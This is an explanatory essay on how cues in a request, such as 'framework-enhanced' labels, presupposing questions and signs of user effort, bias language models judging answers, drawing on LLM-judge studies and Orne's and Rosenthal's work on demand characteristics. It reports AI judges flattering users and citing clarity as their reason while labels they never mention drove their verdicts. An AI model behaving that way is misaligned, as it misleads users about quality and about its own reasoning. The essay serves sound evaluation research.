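# Demand characteristics when language models evaluate their own prompted outputs

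## What can go wrong when a model judges whether a framework improved its answers?

A large language model is a program that replies to text with text, and the text a person gives it is the prompt. Small changes in a prompt can change the reply a lot, so many people write a set of instructions once and add it to every prompt. The instructions might be to take the role of an expert, state assumptions, or check the draft before answering. This reusable set of instructions is a framework. The same model's answer to the same task without the framework is the baseline.

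The easiest way to find out whether a framework works is to ask the model. A model that scores an answer or chooses between answers is called a judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that one kind of answer wins, and it should settle near 50% when the answers are equally good and the judge is fair. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes using models as judges as the dominant method of evaluating language models.

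A person who asks a model whether a framework improved its answers usually hopes that it did, and the request tends to show this. Psychologists call the features of a study that reveal the experimenter's expected result to participants demand characteristics, and the wording of a request to a model can have them too. The model may then comply, meaning that its verdict follows the expected result instead of the quality of the answers. "Comply" here implies nothing about what, if anything, the model intends.

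### An example request and its cues

Suppose a user asks a model how a small bakery should set its prices, reads the answer, pastes in a two-page framework and asks again. Then, in the same conversation, the user writes:

> Answer 1 is your standard answer. Answer 2 is the framework-enhanced answer. I have worked on this framework for three months and want to publish it next week. How much better is the framework-enhanced answer?

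A cue is anything in a request, other than the content of the answers, that suggests which answer should win. This short message contains many cues.

One of the two names, "enhanced", means improved and so already implies the verdict, while "standard" suggests something ordinary. The judge prompt for AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for chat models, avoids this problem by naming the two models only "m" and "M" and describing their outputs as unordered. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces the prompt. Names can affect ratings even when they don't describe quality. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ratings of informativeness rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when an answer carried a false label naming the judge itself as the author. Those labels named ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude rather than a treatment, so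 the result applies to the bakery example only by analogy.

The order of the answers is also a cue, because the framework answer comes last, where a reader would expect the revised version. Some judges also favour one slot regardless of what the order implies, a tendency called position bias. Its size depends heavily on the model. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders, and did not allow ties. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same slot both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of one slot differs from one half. Among 21 judges, they found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a split of roughly 69 to 31. Newer commercial models show less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent,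 Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers for five judges from 2026 and saw at most 6 in 100 verdicts change beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. For a user with a current flagship model, order is probably less of a concern than the rest of the message.

The final question is more troublesome because "how much better" presupposes that the framework answer is better and leaves only the size of the gain open. The model can naturally reply "slightly" or "considerably", but to say "it is worse" it would first have to reject the question. *FramingQA* (2026) treats this as a separate mechanism from social pressure, since the model reasons from a false presupposition in the question even if nobody pushes it to agree. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) examines the same problem in judging. It pairs prompts such as "Does this seem fine?" and "Does this seem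 problematic?" about the same content, because a robust judge should reach the same verdict under both.

Cues also seem to have more effect when they assert something than when they merely raise it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges that inspect the record of another AI system's work. A sentence asserting a verdict moved these judges far more than a sentence asking them to check for one. Although "How much better" is phrased as a question, it works more like an assertion. However, on four of five datasets, cues of failure overturned more correct verdicts than matching cues of success did, so the cue of success that a hopeful framework author supplies may be the weaker kind.

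The user also mentions three months of work and a publication date. These have no bearing on bakery prices, but they indicate which reply the user would welcome, and language models are known to agree with or please the user even when this makes their answers less accurate, a tendency called sycophancy. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models which of two responses was better and added a remark for or against one of them, such as "I think maybe it's A". On average, all six shifted towards the user's stated view. The bakery user never states a view so bluntly, and how far a display of effort has the same effect is a separate question.

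The last cue is the framework itself, which is easy to overlook because it appears earlier in the conversation. A model produces each reply from the text in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and this normally includes earlier messages. The judge in the example therefore reads the whole framework along with the two answers. If the framework promises "more rigorous reasoning" and demands a list of assumptions, the judge sees both a claim that the framework works and a set of criteria that the framework answer follows. Distance may weaken this effect somewhat. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a cue in the middle of the record had roughly half the effect of one in the user's closing message. The conversational format may also have an influence. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) starts from the prediction that a model gives way to a counterargument more readily when a user raises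 it in conversation than when the model sees both positions side by side in a single request.

The bakery request also names no criteria and doesn't allow a tie, whereas a careful request would do both. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B" as an example of a vague judge prompt. The paper's improved version lists accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, asks for a brief justification of each score, and allows a tie. The bakery request's wording also favors one side, which even the vague prompt's wording does not.

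### Why the framework might win

When a model says the framework-enhanced answer is significantly better because it is clearer and more thorough, it may be right. Prompts do affect quality, and some tests can measure this without a judge's opinion because the tasks have right answers. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared structured prompts with the default prompts of HELM, a standard suite of benchmarks. With the best structured prompt, accuracy rose by 6% on average across models. Smaller open models gained most, and OpenAI's o3 Mini gained comparatively little. A favourable verdict is therefore not always flattery. But a change that sounds sensible can also make answers worse, as the title of *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* indicates, so the user can't assume a gain.

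A model that was merely complying would give the same reply. In principle, we can tell the difference by imagining that the user had mislabeled the answers by mistake. If the model would still have praised whatever was labeled "framework-enhanced", its verdict provides no information about the framework.

A bias towards surface features is a different problem, because it needs no cue. Frameworks tend to give answers more headings, more caveats, a more confident tone and usually more words. A judge biased towards these features would prefer the framework answer even if it had no information about what the user hoped for. Length is the classic example, but the evidence on it conflicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred answers with added padding (scores of +0.24 to +0.44), a Claude model preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to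 neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padded answers down, though emotional tone still affected their verdicts. So a framework that lengthens answers may gain or lose from this depending on the judge, and a test with one judge can't separate the framework's merits from that judge's biases. The effect of familiar style is harder to assess. Judges tend to rate their own output above equally good output from others, but in the bakery example the same model wrote both answers.

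Several of these explanations can be true at once. The framework answer might be slightly better, look more professional, and have a name that suggests it should win. The reply "significantly better" would then be partly right. But the user asked how much the answer improved, and compliance and surface bias can inflate that estimate even when the answer did improve.

### Expectation can act on the writing as well as the judging

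The same model also wrote the two answers it is judging, and expectation may have shaped them as well as the verdict. When the bakery user asks for the second answer, the conversation already contains a plain attempt and a statement that better work will follow. The model may write something longer and more visibly careful because the prompt seems to call for it. Asking instead for the baseline afterwards, as "your normal answer, without the framework", invites a plain answer.

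Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, give some support for an effect at this stage. They ran one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on six pairs of prompts that differed only in framing. Prompts framed like an evaluation lengthened the model's visible reasoning by hundreds of characters, and sometimes by more than a thousand. The output was more neatly formatted, with features such as enumerated lists and fenced blocks, but accuracy improved little or inconsistently. The study did not test a framework, and one small open model is weak evidence for models in general. Still, a framework's author should worry about this pattern, since a judge could easily mistake better formatting for a better answer.

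Blinding the judge means hiding which answer received the treatment and what result the user hopes for. This can remove compliance from the judging, but it doesn't remove differences between the answers that come from what the prompt led the model to expect. A user who just wants better bakery advice may not care why the advice improved, but the cause matters if an author claims that the framework's seven steps produced the improvement, because two pages of other text with the same promise might have worked as well.

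### Who did the scoring in public tests

People publish tests of this kind regularly, and they vary a good deal in who, or what, gave the scores.

Meta-Prompt MCP is a tool that supplies a model with official prompting guides from Google and Anthropic. For its *Benchmark Results* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote prompts for five tasks with and without the guides, and a judge gave the baseline prompts an average overall score of 8.6 out of 10 and the tool-assisted prompts 10.0. The results page describes the judge as independent, but it was also Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a separate call removes the earlier conversation but not any preferences the writer and judge share, and the page does not state whether the judge could see which prompts came from the tool. The judge also scored the prompts rather than the answers they lead to, so the result does not directly show whether the guides improved the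 answers.

Using human scorers does not remove the problem if they know which prompt produced each answer. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short raw prompts with versions rewritten from a checklist of role, context and answer format, using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The checklist versions averaged 7.50 out of 8 and the raw ones 5.67. The author team did the scoring with its own rubric, and the paper lists the lack of independent blind raters as a limitation. The rewriting also added information. For example, "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities and vegetarian food. Some of the gain must come from telling the model what the user wanted, which a prompt can do without a checklist.

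The most elaborate example is Hammerstein, a framework by Ray Weiss that borrows a German general's classification of officers as clever or stupid, lazy or industrious. It is a system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the conversation. In *100%, then I tried to break it*, Weiss put six strategy questions to three models with and without the framework. Blind judges from several vendors preferred the framework answer in all 36 ratings. Hammerstein's *We pulled Grok aside and asked what it really thought* describes a later run on Grok 4.20, in which four model judges saw the answers in random order and weren't told which was which. The framework won 22 of 24.

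This design removes most of the cues in the bakery request, and such a high win rate is hard to attribute to compliance with a name the judges never saw. The main remaining explanation is the surface one. The scoring sheet included "framework-fidelity", which favours the answer that had the framework, although Weiss found that dropping this item lowered an overall win rate only from 98% to 96%. The project acknowledges on its benchmark page (Hammerstein, 2026) that judges may reward answers that sound strategic. In May 2026, it was still awaiting results from a double-blind round with human raters and the framework's vocabulary removed.

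A follow-up test on Grok is more informative than the headline figures. A rival prompt, about a third as long and without Hammerstein's special terms, beat the raw model in 21 of 24 ratings. On the same questions, Hammerstein beat the raw model in 19 of 24 ratings and the rival prompt in 17 of 24. Each set of 24 ratings covers only six questions, so small differences mean little, but much of the advantage over the raw model evidently did not depend on this particular framework. Weiss also compared two games of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, one in which a single player used the framework and a control game in which nobody did. The player's language changed between the two games, but the final score did not.

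The same article accidentally demonstrates how a request shapes a model's verdict. When the project posted its results on X, Grok's public reply called the benchmark "solid work". When the author asked the same model through an API for frank, undiplomatic criticism, it called the framework "a specialized idiot-savant for this exact distribution". The API request also included more detail about the method, so tone was not the only difference. But quoting only one reply would badly misrepresent the model's assessment of the framework.

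### Taking the question to a fresh model

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, posted on the forum LessWrong by eggsyntax in September 2025, addresses a related problem, and its advice applies widely. It is written for people who have become convinced, through a long conversation with a model, that they have made a discovery. As a quick check, it recommends taking the idea to a leading model that has not been told about it, preferably from a new account, or at least with memory and personalisation off. The user attaches a document with the evidence and pastes in a ready-made prompt asking for a critical analysis. The prompt avoids suggesting that the work is the user's own because, in eggsyntax's experience, models tend to validate work presented that way. The user should also decide beforehand how much weight to give the reply, because people can very easily explain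 away an unwelcome verdict once they have read it.

If the bakery user asks a fresh model to judge the answers, it won't see the earlier conversation, including the framework text and the signs of months of effort, unless the user pastes them in. This is a real improvement and takes very little work. But if the user copies the old message into the new window, the fresh model will still see the names, the order and the phrase "how much better". The answers also keep their surface features and any effects that expectation had on them while the first model was writing.

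The fresh request can also bias the model against the project. In the recommended prompt, the user mentions that some people have been fooled into believing they are doing interesting research, and asks to what extent this project is a case of that. This is probably a sensible counterweight for someone deep in a mistaken theory, but it makes the check a less neutral measure, especially if cues of failure are as powerful as *Grounded but Not Immune* suggests. eggsyntax also warns that in a long discussion the new model may start to mislead the user in the same way "once it sees what you want". The advice is to use the check as a first filter, then form a testable hypothesis and run an experiment with predictions recorded beforehand.

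## What did psychology learn from participants who guess the hypothesis?

People who take part in an experiment know they are in one, and most wonder what it is for. Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, thought this could change the results. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that participants treat a study partly as a puzzle. They try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find, and then tend to behave in a way that supports it.

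Orne came to this view after his laboratory failed to find a task that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse or soon abandon. The laboratory needed such a task to test whether hypnosis gives one person unusual control over another. One task it tried was adding pairs of random digits, with 224 sums on each sheet and about 2,000 sheets in the pile. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours, while the participant was still working. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They kept going for hours, and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate the idea rather than prove it.

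Orne's explanation was that volunteers, mostly students, shared the experimenter's hope that the study would contribute to science. They wanted to be useful, which to them meant helping the experiment work. At the end of a session, they often asked, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Orne called a participant in this role a "good subject".

The demand characteristics that guide such a person include campus rumours, the recruiting notice, the experimenter's manner and the instructions, but Orne thought people often overlooked the procedure itself. If participants take the same test twice with a treatment in between, any student can tell that the second score is supposed to differ. In the bakery conversation, the user likewise asks the same question twice, with a framework introduced after the first answer. Even without the words "enhanced" and "how much better", this sequence would suggest an improvement.

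Interviews suggested that participants played the role largely without being aware of it, and Orne did not think they were lying. In one of his earlier studies, the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But he also suspected that very obvious cues could backfire, because participants who become fully aware of the desired result may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

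### Sensory deprivation without the deprivation

In sensory deprivation experiments, people spend hours or days cut off from most sights and sounds. Early studies reported hallucinations and other changes in perception. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, points out that the dramatic effects typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through the session, largely regardless of whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. A purely physical effect of isolation should not depend on the planned length of the session.

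Orne and Karl Scheibe therefore ran an experiment, published in 1964, that kept everything about these studies except the deprivation. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes how they treated the ten people in the experimental group. The experimenters screened them for physical and emotional disorders, reassured them repeatedly that the procedure was safe, and had them sign a form releasing the experimenter from legal liability. An emergency tray held syringes and drugs. The room had a red "panic button" that would bring immediate release, and a microphone for reporting anything strange they saw, smelled or felt.

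The researchers told the ten people in the control group that they were controls for a sensory deprivation study, and gave them no screening, form or button. Each participant in both groups spent four hours alone in the same well-lit room, with comfortable seating, food, water and optional arithmetic, and took the same tests before and after.

The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of the 14 measures that the experimenters could quantify, and six differences were significant at the 10% level. A test combining the ranks on all the measures gave a one-tailed probability of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so consistent a difference. The 10% level is lenient and the groups were small, so the consistency is more convincing than any single measure. The controls also had an expectation, because people who hear that they are controls can infer that nothing much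 should happen to them. The experiment therefore compares two sets of expectations and has no group without any.

Orne added that real sensory deprivation might still have effects. But earlier experimenters could not tell how much of what they saw came from the isolation and how much from the panic button. If a framework opens by promising expert-level reasoning, its author has much the same difficulty separating the effect of the framework from the effect of the promise.

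### Predictions from people who never had the treatment

Before running the full experiment, Orne's group described a sensory deprivation study to people who would not undergo it and asked them how they would respond. Their answers closely resembled the published data.

Orne called this procedure a "non-experiment" and grouped it with several other techniques as quasi-controls. The people in it come from the same population as the real participants. They see the room and the equipment, hear the instructions, and fill in the same tests as if they had received the treatment. If their results match the real ones, the procedure alone provided enough information to produce them. A model can serve the same purpose by predicting the winner from a request without seeing the answers.

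Another quasi-control is to ask real participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. However, both the participant and the experimenter have a reason to avoid discovering that the participant guessed its purpose. The participant may have wasted their time, and the experimenter would have to find a replacement. Orne called this shared reluctance a "pact of ignorance". In hypnosis research, Orne also used a quasi-control in which people who could not be hypnotised pretended that they were, in front of an experimenter who didn't know who was pretending. The pretenders often fooled even well-trained hypnotists.

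A match shows only that participants could have guessed the result, not that guessing caused it. Orne illustrates this with sodium amytal, a powerful sedative. If an experimenter showed people three sleeping capsules and asked them to take a concentration test as though they had swallowed the capsules, they would probably do badly. Their results would resemble those of people who took the drug, but nobody would infer that the drug does nothing.

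The experimenter might then change the procedure by presenting the same capsules as a treatment for blood circulation. People who only imagine taking them now have no reason to perform badly. If people who take them still slow down, expectation no longer explains the result. Orne found a result most persuasive when it differed from what outsiders predicted. By this standard, a framework author learns little from a win that anyone could have predicted from the wording of the request.

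### When the expectation belongs to the experimenter

Robert Rosenthal studied a related problem, a kind of expectancy effect in which the experimenter's expectations change the results. This can happen even when participants haven't guessed the hypothesis, and the best-known demonstration used rats.

*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment that Rosenthal ran with Kermit Fode at the University of North Dakota. Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs would be poor at them for genetic reasons. The "bright" rats performed better from the start, and some of the "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. On a questionnaire afterwards, students with "bright" rats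 reported handling them more often and more gently, and being friendlier, more enthusiastic and less talkative with them.

Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) add in *People studying people* that a second experiment at Ohio State University, which used a different learning task, gave the same result. Neither experiment showed signs that the students had falsified their data. The labels seem to have changed how the students behaved, which changed how well the rats learned.

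Demand characteristics and experimenter expectancy can overlap, because participants may pick up cues about what the experimenter hopes to find, but they call for different remedies. If a researcher's expectation is the cause, a second researcher with a different expectation should get a different result. Changing the researcher may not help with demand characteristics, because participants can draw the same conclusion from the same procedure whoever runs it. Orne mentions a colleague's thought experiment in which participants receive written instructions by post and a machine records their responses. This design would largely control experimenter bias, but participants would still wonder what the study was for.

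A framework test can suffer from both demand characteristics and experimenter bias. The author writes the request, and its wording can cue the judge to the result the author hopes for. Authors can also influence the result without cueing the judge, for instance by asking a few helpful follow-up questions in the framework conversation, or by rerunning a disappointing framework answer but keeping a disappointing baseline. Orne lists the selection of cases and the recording and analysis of data among the ways experimenter bias can enter, and using a judge that knows nothing about the framework would not prevent these.

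Clinical trials have to deal with the expectations of both patients and doctors. Orne cites research by Beecher in which injections of salt water had 90% of the effect of morphine on pain from acute battlefield injuries, and 70% after operations in civilian hospitals. Doctors who know which patients have the new drug tend to watch them more closely and hope for better results, and may treat complaints from the placebo group more casually. A doctor who also records the outcome is like a judge who knows which answer had the framework. Trials therefore try to hide which treatment each patient is getting from both the doctor and the patient.

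Even when a trial hides who received the placebo, patients may work it out by noticing that they lack the side effects that others on the ward have. Blinding also doesn't remove the influence of doctors' attitudes. Orne describes a double-blind trial of meprobamate, a tranquilliser that had looked effective in ordinary practice but no better than placebo in careful studies. The drug did better than placebo in patients whose doctors were enthusiastic about medication, but not in those whose doctors were sceptical. The result of a blinded comparison can therefore be correct for one setting but misleading for another.

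### How large are the effects?

Researchers have given very different answers. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin collected 345 studies of expectancy effects between people, or between people and animals, carried out through the 1970s. They measured many of the effects with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Rosnow and Rosenthal give these figures for eight areas of research:

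| Area | Share of studies with a significant result in the predicted direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Judging people | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Judging physical stimuli | 43% | 1.05 |
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |

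More studies reached significance than the roughly 5% expected by chance if expectancy had no effect, so the phenomenon is hard to dismiss. Still, in every area except animal learning, most individual studies failed to find a significant effect. The averages may also be too high. The median effect was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go unreported when the results are uninteresting, and 0.82 in the other studies. Where researchers had specifically guarded against cheating and recording errors, the median was 0.48.

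More recent experiments suggest that the effects are smaller, at least when the cue is mild. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately gave participants cues about what the researchers expected or wanted, and measured how much the participants' behavior changed. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, covering 11 standard economics tasks such as sharing money with a stranger, making a risky investment and pressing keys for ten minutes. In the weak version of the cue, some participants read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected less. The strong version was a request to do more or less, beginning "You will do us a favor if you".

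With the weak cues, the average gap between people pushed up and people pushed down was 0.13 standard deviations. It ranged from near zero for unpaid key-pressing to 0.29 for people deciding how much to return to a partner who had trusted them with money, and in most tasks it was not statistically significant. With the strong cues, the average gap was 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. Each figure is the difference between two opposite pushes, so it does not measure how far either cue moved people from what they would have done without one.

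Researchers can also use the gaps to check whether demand could explain a finding. Suppose they want to know whether pay makes people press keys faster. For the lowest plausible effect, they compare paid participants who were pushed towards less effort with unpaid participants who were pushed towards more. Reversing both pushes gives the highest. With weak cues, de Quidt and colleagues put the effect of pay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With strong cues, the range widened to between 0.23 and 1.21 but still excluded zero, so demand alone is unlikely to explain why paid people worked harder. The method assumes that any hidden cue in the original study is no stronger than the deliberate one.

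The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, whose work de Quidt and colleagues summarise, told survey participants what the researchers expected in studies of free speech, partisan news and racial bias in hiring. In the hiring study, some participants read that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to get more interviews because of historical advantages. Others read that applicants with African American names were expected to get more because companies want a more diverse workforce. These hints had modest effects, similar to those of the weak cues in the economic tasks.

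The figure of 0.13 is not a reliable estimate of the bias in the bakery request, because the participants in these studies never compared two pieces of advice and the user does more than state a prediction. The user mentions three months of work and a publication date, which seems closer to asking for a favour.

### Why the findings disagree

According to Rosnow and Rosenthal, demand characteristics can distort a result only if participants first pick up the cue, then want to act on it, and are able to do so. These conditions may help explain much of the disagreement between studies.

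The strength of the cue matters. In the unpaid key-pressing task, a stated prediction hardly changed behaviour, but a request for a favour had one of the largest effects of any task. This fits poorly with Orne's suspicion that obvious cues work less well than subtle ones. Orne could cite Rosenthal's finding that experimenter bias weakened, or even reversed, when experimenters received extra pay for producing the desired results. But the blunt requests in the economic experiments changed people's behaviour in all 11 tasks. The explanation may be that Orne was thinking about honesty. Someone who reports a hallucination to please the experimenter is misreporting, while someone who gives a stranger more money on request is not. A verdict on two answers is also a report, so a conscientious human judge might resist an obvious cue that a player in an economic game would follow.

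Participants also have motives other than helping science. Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose ran an experiment in which going along with the hypothesis would make participants look bad, and participants chose to protect their image. A modified replication found the opposite, but another team later supported the original result.

A lie detection experiment by Lawrence Gustafson and Orne shows that being told they were caught can affect people in opposite ways, depending on whether they wanted to be detected. They told one group that lie detectors fail on psychopaths and habitual liars, which gave ordinary students a reason to want detection. They told another group that only very intelligent and mature people could avoid detection. After a first trial, the experimenters told a randomly chosen half of each group that their lies had been detected, and told the other half that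 they had not. On the next trial, people who had received the result they wanted showed weaker skin responses when they lied and became harder to detect, while those who had not became easier to detect.

That result also complicates the idea of ability, because people can't simply decide how much their skin will react. But some responses are easier to shift than others. A participant can't cut an already fast reaction time by much, and the average expectancy effect on reaction time was only 0.17, compared with 1.05 for judgements of physical stimuli. Laboratory interviews, at 0.14, fit this pattern less well. In the key-pressing task, strong cues affected unpaid people more than paid ones, as expected if people who are already working hard find each further gain harder.

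A model judge can name a different winner with no extra effort, so effort doesn't keep it from changing its verdict. Writing a better answer is harder, and the evaluation-like prompts that Ahmed and colleagues tried hardly improved accuracy. A cue may therefore inflate a verdict much more easily than it improves the answer being judged.

### How far a model resembles a participant

Orne contrasted physics with psychology by remarking that light rays "do not guess the purpose of the experiment", whereas people may. Orne thought demand characteristics were a problem only in the study of sentient and motivated organisms. Language models don't clearly belong with either light rays or people, because a model can respond to a hint about the purpose of a request whether or not it is sentient or has motives.

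Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Rosnow and Rosenthal recount how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated him in 1904. Hans's accuracy fell when he wore blinders, when the questioner stood further away, and when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question and straightened up as the taps approached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to these movements, which most people didn't know they were making. Pfungst could therefore explain the performance without supposing that Hans wanted to confirm a hypothesis.

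A model could use a cue in a similarly simple way. In its training text, praise probably follows the word "enhanced" more often than criticism does, and this association might be enough to tilt a verdict. Further training on what users like may add something closer to a wish to please, which would bring in sycophancy, but compliance does not require such a wish. Psychologists sometimes work on the motive, for example by promising anonymity so that participants worry less about how they look. It is unclear what this would do to a model. Removing the cue should help whatever the mechanism is, just as blinders stopped Hans from answering correctly regardless of his motive.

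Removing a cue is also far easier with a model than with a person. Someone who has guessed the hypothesis can't unlearn it for a second attempt, which is why Orne needed separate groups and de Quidt and colleagues needed thousands of participants. A user can give a model the same two answers in a new conversation without the word "enhanced", or with the names swapped, and compare the verdicts. Each version needs several runs, since a model's replies can vary even when the request stays the same. Quasi-controls were a way to work around people's memory, so with a model they usefully supplement this comparison but don't replace it.

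Orne's warning that no experiment is free of demand characteristics still applies to some extent. If the framework gives every answer the same distinctive headings, a judge may recognise the treatment from them even after a user deletes the label, much as patients recognise a drug from its side effects.

Running one model a thousand times is more like asking one participant a thousand questions than asking a thousand participants one question each. The runs can show precisely how that model responds to a cue, but they reveal little about other models. Orne noted that a cue that is obvious to psychology students may mean nothing to soldiers. Models may differ just as much in how they respond to cues, as they do in position bias.

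## Do labels change a verdict when the answers stay the same?

Researchers have tested cues by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the information around them, much as a user could do with the names in the bakery request. When that information is a label, any change in the verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs is a label effect.

In some experiments, the judge scores a single answer with and without a label. In others, it compares two labelled answers, then compares them again with the labels swapped and the answers in the same positions. A judge that follows the labels changes its verdict after the swap, while one that ignores them picks the same answer both times, even if it tends to favour the first slot.

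### Labels for date and author

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories, and swapped the labels on each pair. The factual answers came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and the stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The labels appeared below each pair and gave one invented fact about each text, for example that the first "was written recently (in 2025)" and the second in 1950.

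GPT-4o picked the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled "new" and the other "old". With the labels reversed, it picked the first answer in only 42, a shift of 30 percentage points. Across both orders, answers labeled "new" won 65% of their comparisons. Because every answer carried each label once, they would have won 50% if the labels had no effect, so the label's gain was 15 points, half of the shift.

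The table gives the shift for every pair of labels, in percentage points towards the first label named.

| Labels | GPT-4o, factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
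| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All 17 shifts favour the newer or more trustworthy-sounding label. But the smallest are only three or four verdicts in 100, and the paper gives no margins of error, so any one of those could easily be chance. The shift is also a net figure, so it would be zero if swapping the labels moved ten verdicts towards "new" and ten away from it. Because both answers always carry a label, the results can't show whether "new" helped or "old" hurt. The opposing cues that de Quidt and colleagues gave people had the same limitation.

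Using such a label can be reasonable. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. The label "framework-enhanced" would be evidence of the same kind if frameworks usually improved answers. But the user is asking for a verdict to learn whether this framework improved them, so a verdict that relies on the label is circular.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. GPT-4o's shifts for "new" and "old" are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they probably come from the same runs and are not a replication. The other five judges, including an older Gemini model, were not in the earlier paper. The next table gives the shifts for stories, again in percentage points.

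| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |

The largest shift in the table, 74 points, means that stories by a supposedly educated author won 87% of the time. The smallest, 7 points, corresponds to a win rate of 53.5%. No judge was the most or least sensitive to all three labels. GPT-4o had the smallest shift for education, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest for the other two.

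On the factual answers, the "new" label gained 13 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 30 and 37 with GPT-4o, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. "Human" gained only 6 or 7 points over "language model" with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The paper suggests that judges rely more on labels in creative writing because quality there is harder to define. That explanation fits the source labels better than the date labels, which shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3 more on factual answers than on stories. Advice on bakery prices falls between factual answers and creative writing, since some of it can be checked but much of it is a matter of taste.

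Some labels had little or no effect. Gender labels shifted verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, with no pattern across judges. The shifts for ethnicity were also small, although Llama 3's reached 8 points on stories. So the judges weren't simply reacting to any sentence below the answers. Developers may have trained these models not to discriminate by gender or race, and they have much less reason to train a model to disregard the word "enhanced". The author's age is also irrelevant to quality, but all the judges favoured the supposedly older author, by 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29 for Claude 3 Haiku on stories.

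### Judges seldom mention the label

Both papers measured how often the judge mentioned the label when asked for a short reason for its choice. In the 2025 paper, the rate was zero for both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for every label. Both gave clarity, fluency or completeness as reasons, even for choices that changed when only the labels changed.

The 2026 paper found more variation between judges. On factual answers, education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's reasons and the date in 57%, compared with 58% and 46% of Gemma 3's. The other four judges' reasons never mentioned the date, and at most 7% mentioned education. Labels for human or machine authorship appeared in at most 2% of any judge's reasons. On stories, Qwen3's and Gemma 3's reasons mentioned the labels much less often. Education appeared in 13% of Qwen3's reasons for its story verdicts, although the label shifted those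 verdicts by 74 points.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to the label's effect, since it can overstate that effect as well as understate it.

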